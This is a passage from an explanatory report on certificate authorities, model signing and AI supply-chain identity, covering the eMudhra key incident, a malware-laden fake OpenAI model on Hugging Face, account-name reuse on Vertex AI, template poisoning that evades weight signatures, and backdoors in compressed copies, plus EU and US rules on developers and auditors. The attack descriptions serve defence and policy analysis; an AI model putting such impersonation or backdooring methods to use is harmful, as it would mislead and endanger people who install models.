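To stay in a root store, a CA must pass an audit every year. Software makers accept audits under two families of standards. WebTrust, run by the Canadian accountants' body CPA Canada, is common around the world, and European CAs mostly use the standards of ETSI, a European standards institute. Under either system, the auditor compares the CA's conduct with the rules and with the CA's own published practices. The auditor reads records, interviews staff, inspects buildings and tests a sample of certificates.

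Auditors also need approval. CPA Canada licenses the accounting firms that do WebTrust audits, and a national accreditation body must confirm that a firm is competent before it can do ETSI audits. The root programmes make the final decision about whose audits to accept. In 2016, Mozilla stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office after WoSign, a Chinese CA that the office had audited, turned out to have broken the rules many times.

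Audits are good at showing that a CA has the right procedures and usually follows them, but much worse at finding a technical mistake that nobody has thought to look for. The test that exposed eMudhra's keys takes less than a second, and the auditors could have run it. So could Sectigo, which had the public keys when it cross-signed them, and the root programmes, which all had them too.

The CA also chooses and pays its auditor, so a firm that asks awkward questions may lose a client. eMudhra also chose who would review its own security incident. webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026) reports that the company appointed KPMG as an independent external reviewer. KPMG's review may well be thorough, but root programmes decided what to do without waiting for it.

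### Public logs of certificates

DigiNotar could hide its false certificates for weeks because nobody outside the company had a list of what it had issued. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency in response. It lets anyone search for the certificates CAs have issued for a domain.

Before a CA issues a website certificate, it sends a preliminary version to several logs run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the certificate within a set period. The CA embeds the timestamps in the certificate, and the browser rejects the certificate if it has too few. Chrome requires timestamps from at least two logs.

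The design also makes it hard for a log's operator to cheat. The log computes a fingerprint of every certificate, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one is left that depends on every certificate. The operator signs and publishes this final fingerprint. If the operator later removes or alters an entry, the final fingerprint changes, and anyone who kept the old one can tell. Because each level halves the number of fingerprints, proving that a certificate is in a log of a billion takes only about 30 steps.

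As Helme puts it, the logs detect false certificates but do not prevent them. A log accepts any certificate that leads back to a root on its list, and its operator doesn't check with Calder Ridge first. The attackers who hijacked three national registries in September 2026 got their certificates logged. A person with eMudhra's keys could also have logged a forged certificate and then used it in Chrome until somebody noticed.

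The logs do change the forger's choices, though. To attack browser users, he must publish his forgery where the victim may notice it. To keep it secret, he has to attack programs that don't require timestamps. The empty logs are therefore good evidence that nobody used eMudhra's keys against Chrome, but they can't show whether anyone used them against the hospital's Python script.

### Incident reports and removal

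Between audits, root programmes learn about a CA mainly from its mistakes. A CA that breaks a rule must publish a report on what went wrong and how it will prevent a repeat, usually on Mozilla's bug tracker, Bugzilla, where anyone can ask questions. By 10 November, 124 people were following the *eMudhra* ticket there.

Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a practitioner's commentary, argues that a good incident report should be boring and describes how these reports go wrong. Some CAs write that "we had a bug" or that a reviewer missed something, without asking why the bug was possible or why one reviewer was the only safeguard. Some promise improvements and never make them. Others argue that the rule they broke has nothing to do with security, or ask for it to be changed while the incident is still open.

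Readers of these reports look for patterns, and Google acted on one in May 2025. Its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new website certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, of Taiwan, and Netlock, of Hungary. Google described repeated breaches of the rules, broken promises to improve and no measurable progress over the previous year, but it did not accuse either company of certifying an impostor. Its policy is that a CA's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk it brings, and it decided that these two did not meet that standard.

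Websites had two months' notice. Chrome continued to trust certificates that CAs had logged by 31 July 2025 and rejected later ones. Such a cut-off is enforceable because it relies on timestamps from the public logs, which a CA cannot backdate without the log operator's help. A CA can put any date in the certificate itself, and WoSign had backdated certificates to get around an earlier deadline.

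Google treated eMudhra's last root in Chrome the same way. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) set a cut-off of 16 November. Nobody had shown that other keys under this root were weak, but it was up to eMudhra to show that the danger was over. Google acted because eMudhra had not convincingly answered its questions about how it handled its keys.

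A regulator would find it hard to act so quickly on so little. Root programmes can because a CA has no legal right to a place in the store, and the process includes no court or tribunal to which it can appeal. One may reasonably worry about this, since Google also runs a CA and so decides whether to trust its own competitors. I know of no sign that commercial rivalry played a part in the eMudhra case, where Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft also acted.

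The threat of removal is weaker against a large CA. By 2017, Google had lost confidence in Symantec, which had bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010, after years of faulty certificates. So many websites depended on Symantec that Chrome withdrew its trust in stages over more than a year, while Symantec sold the business to DigiCert. Chrome gave two smaller CAs, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, only two months. An AI scheme with only two or three issuers would do well in the weakest-link calculation, but its supervisors would find it hard to remove any of them.

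Distrusting even a small CA harms its honest customers. After eMudhra's first root lost its trusted status, people complained to Mozilla that two Indian government websites no longer loaded. A group of American customers with about 30,800 certificates moved from that root to eMudhra's other one in October, and then had to move again. They were probably members of InCommon, a certificate service for American universities. InCommon switched to another CA in November and told institutions to replace their certificates within a week. eMudhra gave up the website certificate business, which had brought in 1% of its revenue.

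### Revoking thousands of certificates at once

A CA can also find that it has made the same mistake in a batch of certificates. The rules for website certificates then give it 24 hours or five days to revoke them all, depending on the mistake. GoDaddy and HARICA, a CA run by Greek universities, both had to carry out mass revocations in 2026.

CAs find it hard to meet the deadlines for revoking certificates. In July 2024 DigiCert discovered that it had left out an underscore in one of its checks on control of a domain, and had to revoke 83,267 certificates within a day. One customer persuaded an American court to block the revocation temporarily, and DigiCert gave some operators of critical services a few extra days. The customers had almost certainly controlled their domains despite the faulty check. But a root programme that excuses harmless mistakes has to decide which mistakes are harmless,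 and it usually has to rely on the account of the CA that made them.

Revocation then works only if the relying party's software checks for it. Many programs that do check accept the certificate if they get no response, because otherwise an outage at the CA would cut people off from thousands of websites. An attacker who can redirect the engineer's connection to a false server can usually block the check as well. In *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla's announcement of the incident, Jackson therefore told the makers of other software that they could rely on eMudhra's revocations only if their programs reliably checked for them and rejected a certificate when the revocation information was missing. Otherwise, they needed to block the intermediate certificates directly or consider removing the roots.

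### What email and code signing lack

Much of this supervision applies only to websites. CAs that issue email or code-signing certificates must also follow the CA/Browser Forum's rules and pass audits, but the browsers' own safeguards worked best in October 2026.

| Safeguard | Website certificates | Email certificates | Code-signing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
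| Software insists on public logging | Yes, in the major browsers | No | No |
| Chrome's blocking and cut-off dates | Yes | No | No |
| Who can act against a bad CA | Browser makers | Makers of email programs | Mainly makers of operating systems |

If a careless CA issued an impostor an email certificate in the name of Calder Ridge AI Ltd, the lab would have no compulsory log to search. It would probably learn of the fraud only when a recipient asked about a strange message, much as Microsoft learned of VeriSign's mistake from a routine email.

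The two code-signing keys in the eMudhra case show the same gap. The logs hold website certificates, so the absence of forged certificates there could reassure people about the six website CAs but not about the other two. Anyone who had recovered the number 66 could have signed a program in Calder Ridge's name, and India's response team warned that forged certificates could make malicious software look as though a trusted publisher had signed it.

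Chrome's decisions do not carry over to email either. Its cut-off dates for Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock and eMudhra cover only website certificates, so an email program with its own list of CAs could keep trusting all three. A cut-off for email would also be harder to enforce because, without timestamps from a log, the program would have to rely on the date the distrusted CA wrote in the certificate.

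A CA's failure is also harder to deal with for signed files than for websites. A browser checks a website's certificate each time it makes a new connection, so blocking a failed CA protects people the next time they connect. The hospital engineer checks the signature on a model only once, when she installs it. If the CA behind that signature fails six months later, the model will already be running, and nothing in the present system will prompt her to check the signature again.

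## Certifying who developed a model

The impostors described so far had to obtain or forge a certificate. Someone posing as an AI developer usually doesn't need one, because many people get models from sharing sites and rely on the names they see there. In April 2026, The Hacker News reports, OpenAI introduced Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text. Within weeks, a fake version topped the trending list on Hugging Face, one of the most widely used of these sites.

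HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake OpenAI model that the security company found on 7 May. It was in a repository (a folder for one model's files) that belonged to an account named Open-OSS. Whoever ran the account had copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's own PDF. Unlike the original, the copy told users to run a program from the repository, and the program installed malware on Windows computers.

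The repository reached first place on the trending list in under 18 hours, showing about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked the model had names in one of two patterns, and most of those names were a first name, a surname and three digits. This suggests that a program created the accounts. The download count therefore gives little idea of how many people ran the malware. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

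The impostor did not need OpenAI's password or domain, and did not even put "OpenAI" in the account name. A visitor who saw 244,000 downloads could easily assume that somebody else had checked who made the model.

### Account names and badges

On Hugging Face, a model's full name is the account's name followed by the model's, as in Open-OSS/privacy-filter. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that no two accounts can have the same name at the same time. But any number of accounts can publish a model called privacy-filter. A user creates an account for an organisation by filling in a web form, according to Hugging Face's *Managing organizations*.

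Some organisations also have a "verified" badge. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*, the badge requires a verified domain name and a paid Team or Enterprise plan. It is therefore close to a domain-validated certificate. Hugging Face mentions no check on the legal entity, so an impostor who registered a lookalike domain and paid for a plan could probably get a badge. An honest lab with a free account has no badge, so users can't treat a missing one as a warning.

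GitHub's *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization* describes a similar badge on the code-sharing site that also depends on owning a domain. Other sites build on these checks. According to *Get a verified checkmark*, Evaluation Cards marks test results as verified when developers and evaluators submit them through their organisation's Hugging Face account. The mark shows where the results came from. Readers who think it means somebody repeated the tests make the same mistake as people who misread a valid class 1 signature.

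### Lookalike and recycled names

In 2025, a group of Chinese researchers searched Hugging Face for names that imitate popular ones.

| What they searched | Number | Lookalikes | How many seemed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, against the 100 most downloaded | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% had suspicious and harmful features |
| Datasets, against the 100 top trending | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% showed signs of deliberate impersonation, judging by a sample |
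| Organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent |

Most of the 1,574 lookalike models were apparently harmless. If Hugging Face had blocked them all, about nine in ten of the people affected would have done nothing obviously wrong. The search also covered only imitations of the most popular models, so it could not show how often anyone imitates a smaller lab like Calder Ridge.

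Software has trouble telling the two kinds apart because honest developers also give models nearly identical names. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, notes that a small change to a familiar name is a warning sign in ordinary software libraries. With models, such changes are normal naming practice. Calder Ridge might publish calder-8b, calder-8b-v2 and calder-8b-chat, and an impostor's calder-8b-v3 would fit in. A filter for misspellings would very likely also have missed the fake Privacy Filter, which copied the model's name and put an unrelated account name in front of it.

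Names can also change hands. When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anybody can register the name and upload a model under the old title. Unit 42 compares two ways this can happen. If Calder Ridge simply deletes its account, the hospital's scripts stop working, and someone will probably ask why. But if Calder Ridge first transfers its models to a lab that has bought it, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the scripts keep working and nobody edits them. If the buyer then deletes the old account and a stranger registers the name, Hugging Face stops redirecting and delivers the stranger's model, and the hospital gets no warning because its scripts never stopped working.

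Unit 42 tested this on Google's cloud service, Vertex AI, which can install models directly from Hugging Face. Several of the models it offered came from deleted accounts but still had a green check mark, which meant that Google had confirmed the model could run there, not who had made it. The researchers registered one of the deleted accounts' names and uploaded their own model, and Vertex AI installed it. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and thousands of open-source projects had the same weakness. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist.

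Unit 42 recommends that scripts specify the exact version of a model by its identifier, or that organisations keep their own copy. These measures would protect the hospital after the engineer had chosen the right model, but would not help the engineer choose it.

### How model signing works

A model usually consists of many files. The weights may fill dozens of them, and others contain settings or the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, formalised a standard way to sign all these files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

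Calder Ridge's signing program computes a fingerprint of each file, lists the files with their fingerprints and signs the list. The signature goes into a small separate file, so the model doesn't change. After the engineer downloads everything, her program checks the signature on the list, recomputes the fingerprints from her copies and compares them with the list. This exposes any changed weight and any file that an attacker has removed or swapped.

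A signature protects only the files the developer signs. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers commonly sign a model's weights but not its templates, the standard text that software wraps around a user's request. An attacker can then change the model's behaviour by altering a template, while the signature on the weights remains valid. Signing the whole release would prevent this attack, but developers rarely do so on open sharing sites.

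OMS also lets the signer choose which kind of key to use. Calder Ridge could use a certificate from a CA, a certificate it made itself, a key with no certificate, or a free service called Sigstore. A valid OMS signature can therefore come with a carefully checked company name or with no evidence of identity, so the engineer has to know which kind she is looking at.

### Signing with an email account

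The OpenSSF's signing tool uses Sigstore unless the signer chooses another method. Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* describes how its CA, Fulcio, issues certificates. If Ruth Pellow signed a model for Calder Ridge, the process would go as follows.

1. Her program generates a new key pair in the computer's memory, and she logs in with her Google, Microsoft or GitHub account.
2. The login provider gives the program a signed token with her email address.
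3. The program sends Fulcio the token, the public key and proof that it has the private key.
4. Fulcio checks the provider's signature on the token. It puts her email address and the provider's name into a certificate and records the certificate in a public log.
5. The program signs the list of fingerprints and stores the signature and certificate in a second public log, which records the time.

The certificate is valid for only ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, and the program never saves the private key to disk. The engineer can still check the signature years later, because the second log shows that Pellow signed while the certificate was valid. Discarding the key avoids most of the trouble with revocation, since a thief can't steal a key that no longer exists, but he can still steal Pellow's login and get a new certificate in her name.

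Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges this risk and relies on the logs to expose it. Calder Ridge could search them for certificates it did not request, which it cannot do with ordinary email certificates. But Sigstore does not watch the logs for its users, and it warns that misconduct may go unnoticed if nobody else watches them.

#### Why this is class 1

Fulcio accepts a valid login as proof that the person owns the account. For an email login, Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* requires the provider to have marked the address as verified, and Fulcio then copies the address into the certificate. Nobody checks the signer's legal name or employer. The result is in substance a class 1 certificate, though it is newer and better logged than the ones VeriSign sold.

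For today's mailbox-validated certificates, the CA/Browser Forum forbids a CA to delegate the check of an email address, whereas Sigstore leaves that check to Google, Microsoft or GitHub. Sigstore's approach isn't necessarily weaker, because a login provider can ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, while a CA that sends an email will accept an answer from anyone who can read the mailbox.

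Developers can also let an automated system sign. On GitHub, the certificate then names the repository and the procedure that built the model instead of a person's address. An attacker would need control of that repository, and Pellow's password alone might not be enough to get it. But the certificate still identifies an account without showing which company is behind it.

#### The verifier must know whom to expect

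According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the manual for the signing tool, a developer can sign a model with the default settings. Verification has no defaults, so the engineer checking the signature must enter the email address she expects and the login provider that should have confirmed it.

IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, tells users to check each Granite model against the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and a login service at ibm.com. A valid signature shows that IBM's own login service recognised the signer as the holder of that address. A user who finds the address on IBM's website must still be sure the site is really IBM's. For a well-known company, the website is a reasonable place to start, and the user can save the address and use it to check every later release.

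### Who signs and who checks

*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that a participant at an industry meeting in September 2024 described confirming that a downloaded model came from its claimed author as an open problem. Six months later NVIDIA began signing every model it publishes in its own catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* calls the company the first major model hub to do so. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the designers of the OMS standard also integrated it into Kaggle, Google's data-science site. IBM still called signing experimental in its instructions for Granite, and the developers of the signing tool labelled the October 2025 version "alpha", meaning an early release.

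Recipients have been slower to check signatures than publishers have been to sign. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, found that some publishers signed their models but that checking a model on download was still a manual step. Engineers can skip that step, and download scripts omit it unless someone adds it.

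Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced in June that developers could publish from an automated build system without storing a secret token there, where it could be stolen. The change protects Calder Ridge's account against intruders, but it does not help the engineer tell that account from an impostor's.

### What signatures could have done about the fake Privacy Filter

If OpenAI had signed the genuine model, the impostor would have had several options, any of which could have fooled someone who knew nothing about OpenAI's signing practices.

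| What the impostor does | What the user's program finds | What the user must know to spot the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the model unsigned | No signature | That OpenAI signs its models |
| Signs through Sigstore with a free webmail account | A valid signature and an unfamiliar address | Which address OpenAI signs with |
| Signs with a class 2 certificate for a shell company | A valid signature and that company's name | That OpenAI signs in its own name |
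| Registers a namesake company and gets a class 2 certificate for it | A valid signature and a name like OpenAI's | OpenAI's registration number |

The first option, leaving the model unsigned, would have been the easiest and probably good enough, because so many genuine models have no signature that one more would not have stood out.

Users need to know different things to check the two classes. Nearly everyone who went looking for Privacy Filter knew that OpenAI had made it, but few would have known which email address the company uses to sign. A class 2 certificate lets the user check for the company's name instead, which is easier to remember. The impostor would have had to deceive a CA to get one in OpenAI's name and number, which is harder than opening a webmail account. Class 2 would help less with a lab the user had never heard of, because she wouldn't recognize its address or its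 legal name.

OpenAI could have told users which Hugging Face account was its own without a certificate. The fake model card linked to OpenAI's real PDF. If the PDF had named OpenAI's official account, a careful reader who followed the link could have seen that Open-OSS was a different account. Software could have made the comparison if the PDF had included a signer's address or a list of fingerprints. The impostor could have removed the link, but users could still have found the PDF on OpenAI's website.

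A sharing site could also warn visitors when a new account copies an established developer's model card. The site would need to allow for the many people who republish models honestly and copy the card along with the files.

### Copies that someone else made

About two weeks before HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter, another account had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical malicious program. Five had names containing "GGUF", a file format for compressed models. The uploader may have chosen those names deliberately. People who want a compressed model often get it from a stranger, so they don't expect the account to belong to the developer.

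Quantisation compresses a model by rounding its weights, for example from 16 bits each to 4, which lets the model fit on an ordinary computer. But rounding changes every file of weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that signatures therefore protect the original weights, while many people run a compressed copy.

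The person who made the compressed copy can sign it too. That signature proves who made the copy, but a dishonest person could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger, and the signature would still be valid. To rule this out, a user can compress the signed original again and check that the result matches the copy bit for bit.

Liu and Tsai checked the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 for the information an outsider would need to repeat the compression. Of these, 198 contained a usable file, but none had all the information. The source material was available for 148, but all 198 lacked details of the computing environment, such as the settings of the compiler, the program that turns source code into software. These settings can affect how the software rounds a number, and a tiny difference is enough to change the fingerprint.

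The problem seems to be mainly record-keeping. In a trial with four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the usual 4-bit files from the published details alone. When they supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave the same result on every machine they tested and made the model only 0.06% worse on a standard measure of text prediction.

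They also tried a looser test that would accept small differences between two copies and look for signs of tampering. It caught random changes above a certain level but missed a targeted edit, so they recommend exact repetition. An exact match shows only that the copy is faithful to the original weights. If those weights were malicious, an honestly compressed copy would still pass.

Developers can avoid much of this by making their own compressed copies. IBM does this for Granite, using an automated process that IBM's *gguf* describes. If Calder Ridge did the same, it could sign both versions, and the hospital could insist on Calder Ridge's signature for either. Otherwise the engineer has to rely on Calder Ridge's claim to have developed the original and someone else's claim to have made this copy from it. Outsiders can test the second claim by repeating the compression, but this doesn't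 test the first.

### Who trained the original?

The signer of an original model may not be its developer either, since anyone who has the files can sign them. For example, a screenshot in NVIDIA's announcement shows a "Signed" badge on Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue. Meta developed the model, but NVIDIA signed it as the publisher of that copy. A user who assumed the signer was the developer would be wrong, even though nobody had misled her.

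Sigstore's log offers some evidence of who had a model first, because each entry shows that a piece of data existed before a certain time. If Calder Ridge signs its model on the day of release, anyone who downloads and signs the files will have a later entry, so the earliest signer is more likely to be the developer. This inference fails if a thief or a contractor had the weights before the release and signed them first. It also fails if Calder Ridge doesn't sign, because the earliest entry will then belong to a stranger. A copy with even one altered weight has a different fingerprint, so the log won't link it to the original model's entries.

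Maruseac and colleagues hope to add more information to OMS signatures, including the sources of the training data and the hardware used. This would give investigators specific claims to compare with other records. A signature would still show only that the signer had made those claims.

Hugging Face sorts models by their relation to one another. Since May 2026, visitors have been able to hide fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions and see only base models. Uploaders generally declare these relations themselves, so an impostor who uploaded Calder Ridge's model without naming its source might appear among the original developers.

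### What the law means by "provider" and "developer"

Even if investigators could establish exactly who did what, they would still need a definition of "developer", and the laws that regulate AI models define the term differently.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts the main duties on a model's "provider", the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. If a research subsidiary of Calder Ridge AI Ltd trained a model and the parent company released it under its own name, the parent would probably be the provider. A contractor that did all the training for Calder Ridge might have no such duties.

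The European Commission has published guidelines with examples for joint projects and for models that a third party develops. They are not binding, but Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that they will guide enforcement. They cover general-purpose models, which the Commission identifies partly by a training threshold of 10^23 operations, or individual calculations.

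A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk, according to a passage that PYMNTS quotes. The Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The law firm Orrick stresses in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that this is only an indication, and that the new provider's duties are limited to the modification. The test doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

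A company can be a model's provider without having done any of its training. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if the original developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider instead. A certificate naming this company as "provider" would be legally correct but would probably mislead the hospital engineer about where the model came from.

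#### California

The definition of "developer" in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is closer to the everyday meaning. It covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A parent company that ordered the training and a subsidiary that carried it out might therefore both be developers.

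Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, notes that this figure includes the revenue of affiliates. If Calder Ridge belonged to a bigger group, its own accounts would not be enough to determine whether it was a large developer.

Later training also counts towards the 10^26 operations, according to *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained*, a guide by Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software. This makes fine-tuned models harder to classify. Suppose Calder Ridge used 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model, and Thornbury AI, another invented company, used 5 × 10^25 more to fine-tune it and released the result.

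Thornbury used about 83% as much computing as the original model took, far more than a third, so the EU would probably treat it as the provider of the modified version. Calder Ridge's model is below California's threshold, but the improved version is above it, at 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total. If the law adds the two amounts together, Thornbury is a frontier developer even though it did less than half of the computing. If only a company's own computing counts, neither company is.

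| Organisation | Provider in the EU? | Frontier developer in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Calder Ridge | Yes, of the original | No |
| Thornbury | Probably, of the modified version | Only if Calder Ridge's computing counts too |
| Someone who compresses Thornbury's model | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| A site that only stores the files | No | No |

Other American states define "developer" differently. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* reports that Colorado's law and similar bills also count companies that intentionally and substantially modify an AI system. The definitions may also change, since California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definition. A certificate that used only the word "developer" could therefore be true in one place and false in another, or become false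 without any change at the company.

The laws use numbers, which are easier to test than a general idea of who "made" a model. But while a CA can look up Calder Ridge's registration in a public register, there is no such register for the computing behind a training run. The company and whoever rented it the chips have the best records. Thornbury might not know how much computing Calder Ridge used. For such cases, the guidelines set fixed figures of a third of 10^23 operations for most general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk. Thornbury could compare its own records with these figures, but a CA would need access to those records to confirm the answer.

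## How governments are starting to approve AI auditors

A government can decide for itself which firms are approved AI auditors and publish its decisions. An official list of auditors should therefore be easier to build than an official list of who developed which model.

California, Illinois and Virginia passed laws on third-party AI audits in 2026, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition is an advocacy group that advised on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified for the Californian ones, so it has an interest in presenting them as a success. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but it does not approve auditors. California will approve them, though AI developers there don't have to hire one. Virginia has only ordered a study so far.

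### California's register of auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). AB 1405 creates a register that auditors must join. SB 813 creates a separate, selective status for auditors with proven expertise. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both.

The register is due by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The text of the law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems needed for an AI system or model to comply with state law. Penhallow would probably have to register if it checked whether Calder Ridge had followed the safety framework that Californian law requires large developers to publish, but probably not if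 it only tested whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A firm that does no compliance audits can still call itself an AI auditor without registering, because AB 1405 does not restrict the title.

To register, Penhallow would pay an annual fee and file:

- its business name and contact details
- the Californian laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations
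- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which cites the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable

Penhallow may black out trade secrets in the procedure. The agency then issues a unique registration number and publishes it with the information Penhallow filed.

AB 1405 does not require the agency to check any of this information before registering an applicant, and it lists no grounds for refusing one. Applicants must give a business name, whereas a certificate authority would ask for a legal name and a company number. The agency can write further regulations, so it may add checks before the register opens.

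Most of the law's requirements apply after registration. Auditors must meet rules on competence and conflicts of interest, keep their evidence for ten years, and update their entries within 90 days of any important change. A CA, by comparison, must revoke a certificate within five days of learning that the details in it are materially out of date.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, and it can remove an auditor that has broken the law and refer the case to the state's Attorney General. It must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the removal. A CA facing removal from a root store has no such legal protection. The California Board of Accountancy, which already regulates licensed accountants, handles investigations of them.

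### California's selective tier

SB 813 calls its approved bodies "independent verification organisations", or IVOs. An IVO is an auditor that the agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to assess them. A July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026), described IVOs as "effectively super-auditors". The draft it analysed would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and a more demanding one for safety. The legislature dropped the commission and both sets of standards but kept the IVOs.

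The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires much more evidence than the register does. An applicant must show that it is qualified, address each of the agency's criteria, and set out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. It must also supply any documents the agency needs to verify the application. When writing its criteria, the agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess risks, has expert staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses.

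Because applicants propose their own methods, two IVOs could test the same model in different ways and both keep their status. A reader would have to look up each IVO's methods, as with a CA's practice statement. SB 813 helps somewhat by requiring each IVO to send the agency and the legislature a summary of its methods every year. Each year, the IVO must also report any change in its funding that bears on its independence.

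The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must take account of false statements in applications and reports, poor records, conflicts of interest, conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's competence, and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters for identity as well as secrecy, because an intruder in Penhallow's systems could send out reports in its name.

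SB 813 does not require the agency to publish a list of IVOs. The agency must publish its criteria and requirements, and state that publishing them does not endorse any AI system or model. An IVO that conducts compliance audits would appear in the AB 1405 register and could mention its designation under "certifications", but that entry would be the IVO's own claim. Under SB 813, an IVO need not conduct compliance audits, so some may have no reason to join the register. The agency may well publish a list anyway, because the designation would be of little use to strangers without one.

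California law sets a deadline of 1 January 2028 only for the application rules, criteria and procedures for certifying organisations that verify AI. The first designations could come later, so press reports have been too optimistic about the timing. For example, the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on a state senator's website, reports that the state must certify these organisations by that date.

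It is also unclear how many firms will apply. Under an early draft, a developer could have used its model's certification as a defence against lawsuits over injury or damage. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. The law also states that nobody has to hire an IVO to develop or deploy a model in California. A developer would therefore pay for an IVO mainly to reassure customers, insurers or other governments.

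### The Illinois audit requirement

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an article by lawyers at the firm Skadden. The article describes Illinois as the first state to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor each year. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the law otherwise closely follows those of California and New York. The law uses California's thresholds for frontier models and "large" developers.

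The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires a large developer to retain an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, if that is later. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer chooses the auditor, which doesn't need the state's approval before it starts work.

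The state can judge the auditor only after the audit, from the report. The report must describe the methods used, name everyone involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Illinois doesn't approve auditors, so it has no approval to withdraw. If Calder Ridge hired an unqualified firm, the Attorney General could seek a penalty from Calder Ridge of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the firm could continue to work for other clients.

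However, Illinois will keep a public list of large frontier developers. From January 2027, each must file a statement listing the names it does business under, its main address, its significant owners and three contacts. It must renew the statement at least once a year. The published list leaves out the contact details. A developer that fails to file, or doesn't correct false information, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

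For the hospital engineer, this list could be the first official source on whether Calder Ridge is a large frontier developer. The list relies on self-reported information, but the penalties and the disclosure of owners make it harder for a shell company to get on it and stay there. It covers only companies above the revenue threshold, so the engineer can't conclude anything about a small lab from its absence. It also doesn't show which models a company trained.

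### Virginia's study

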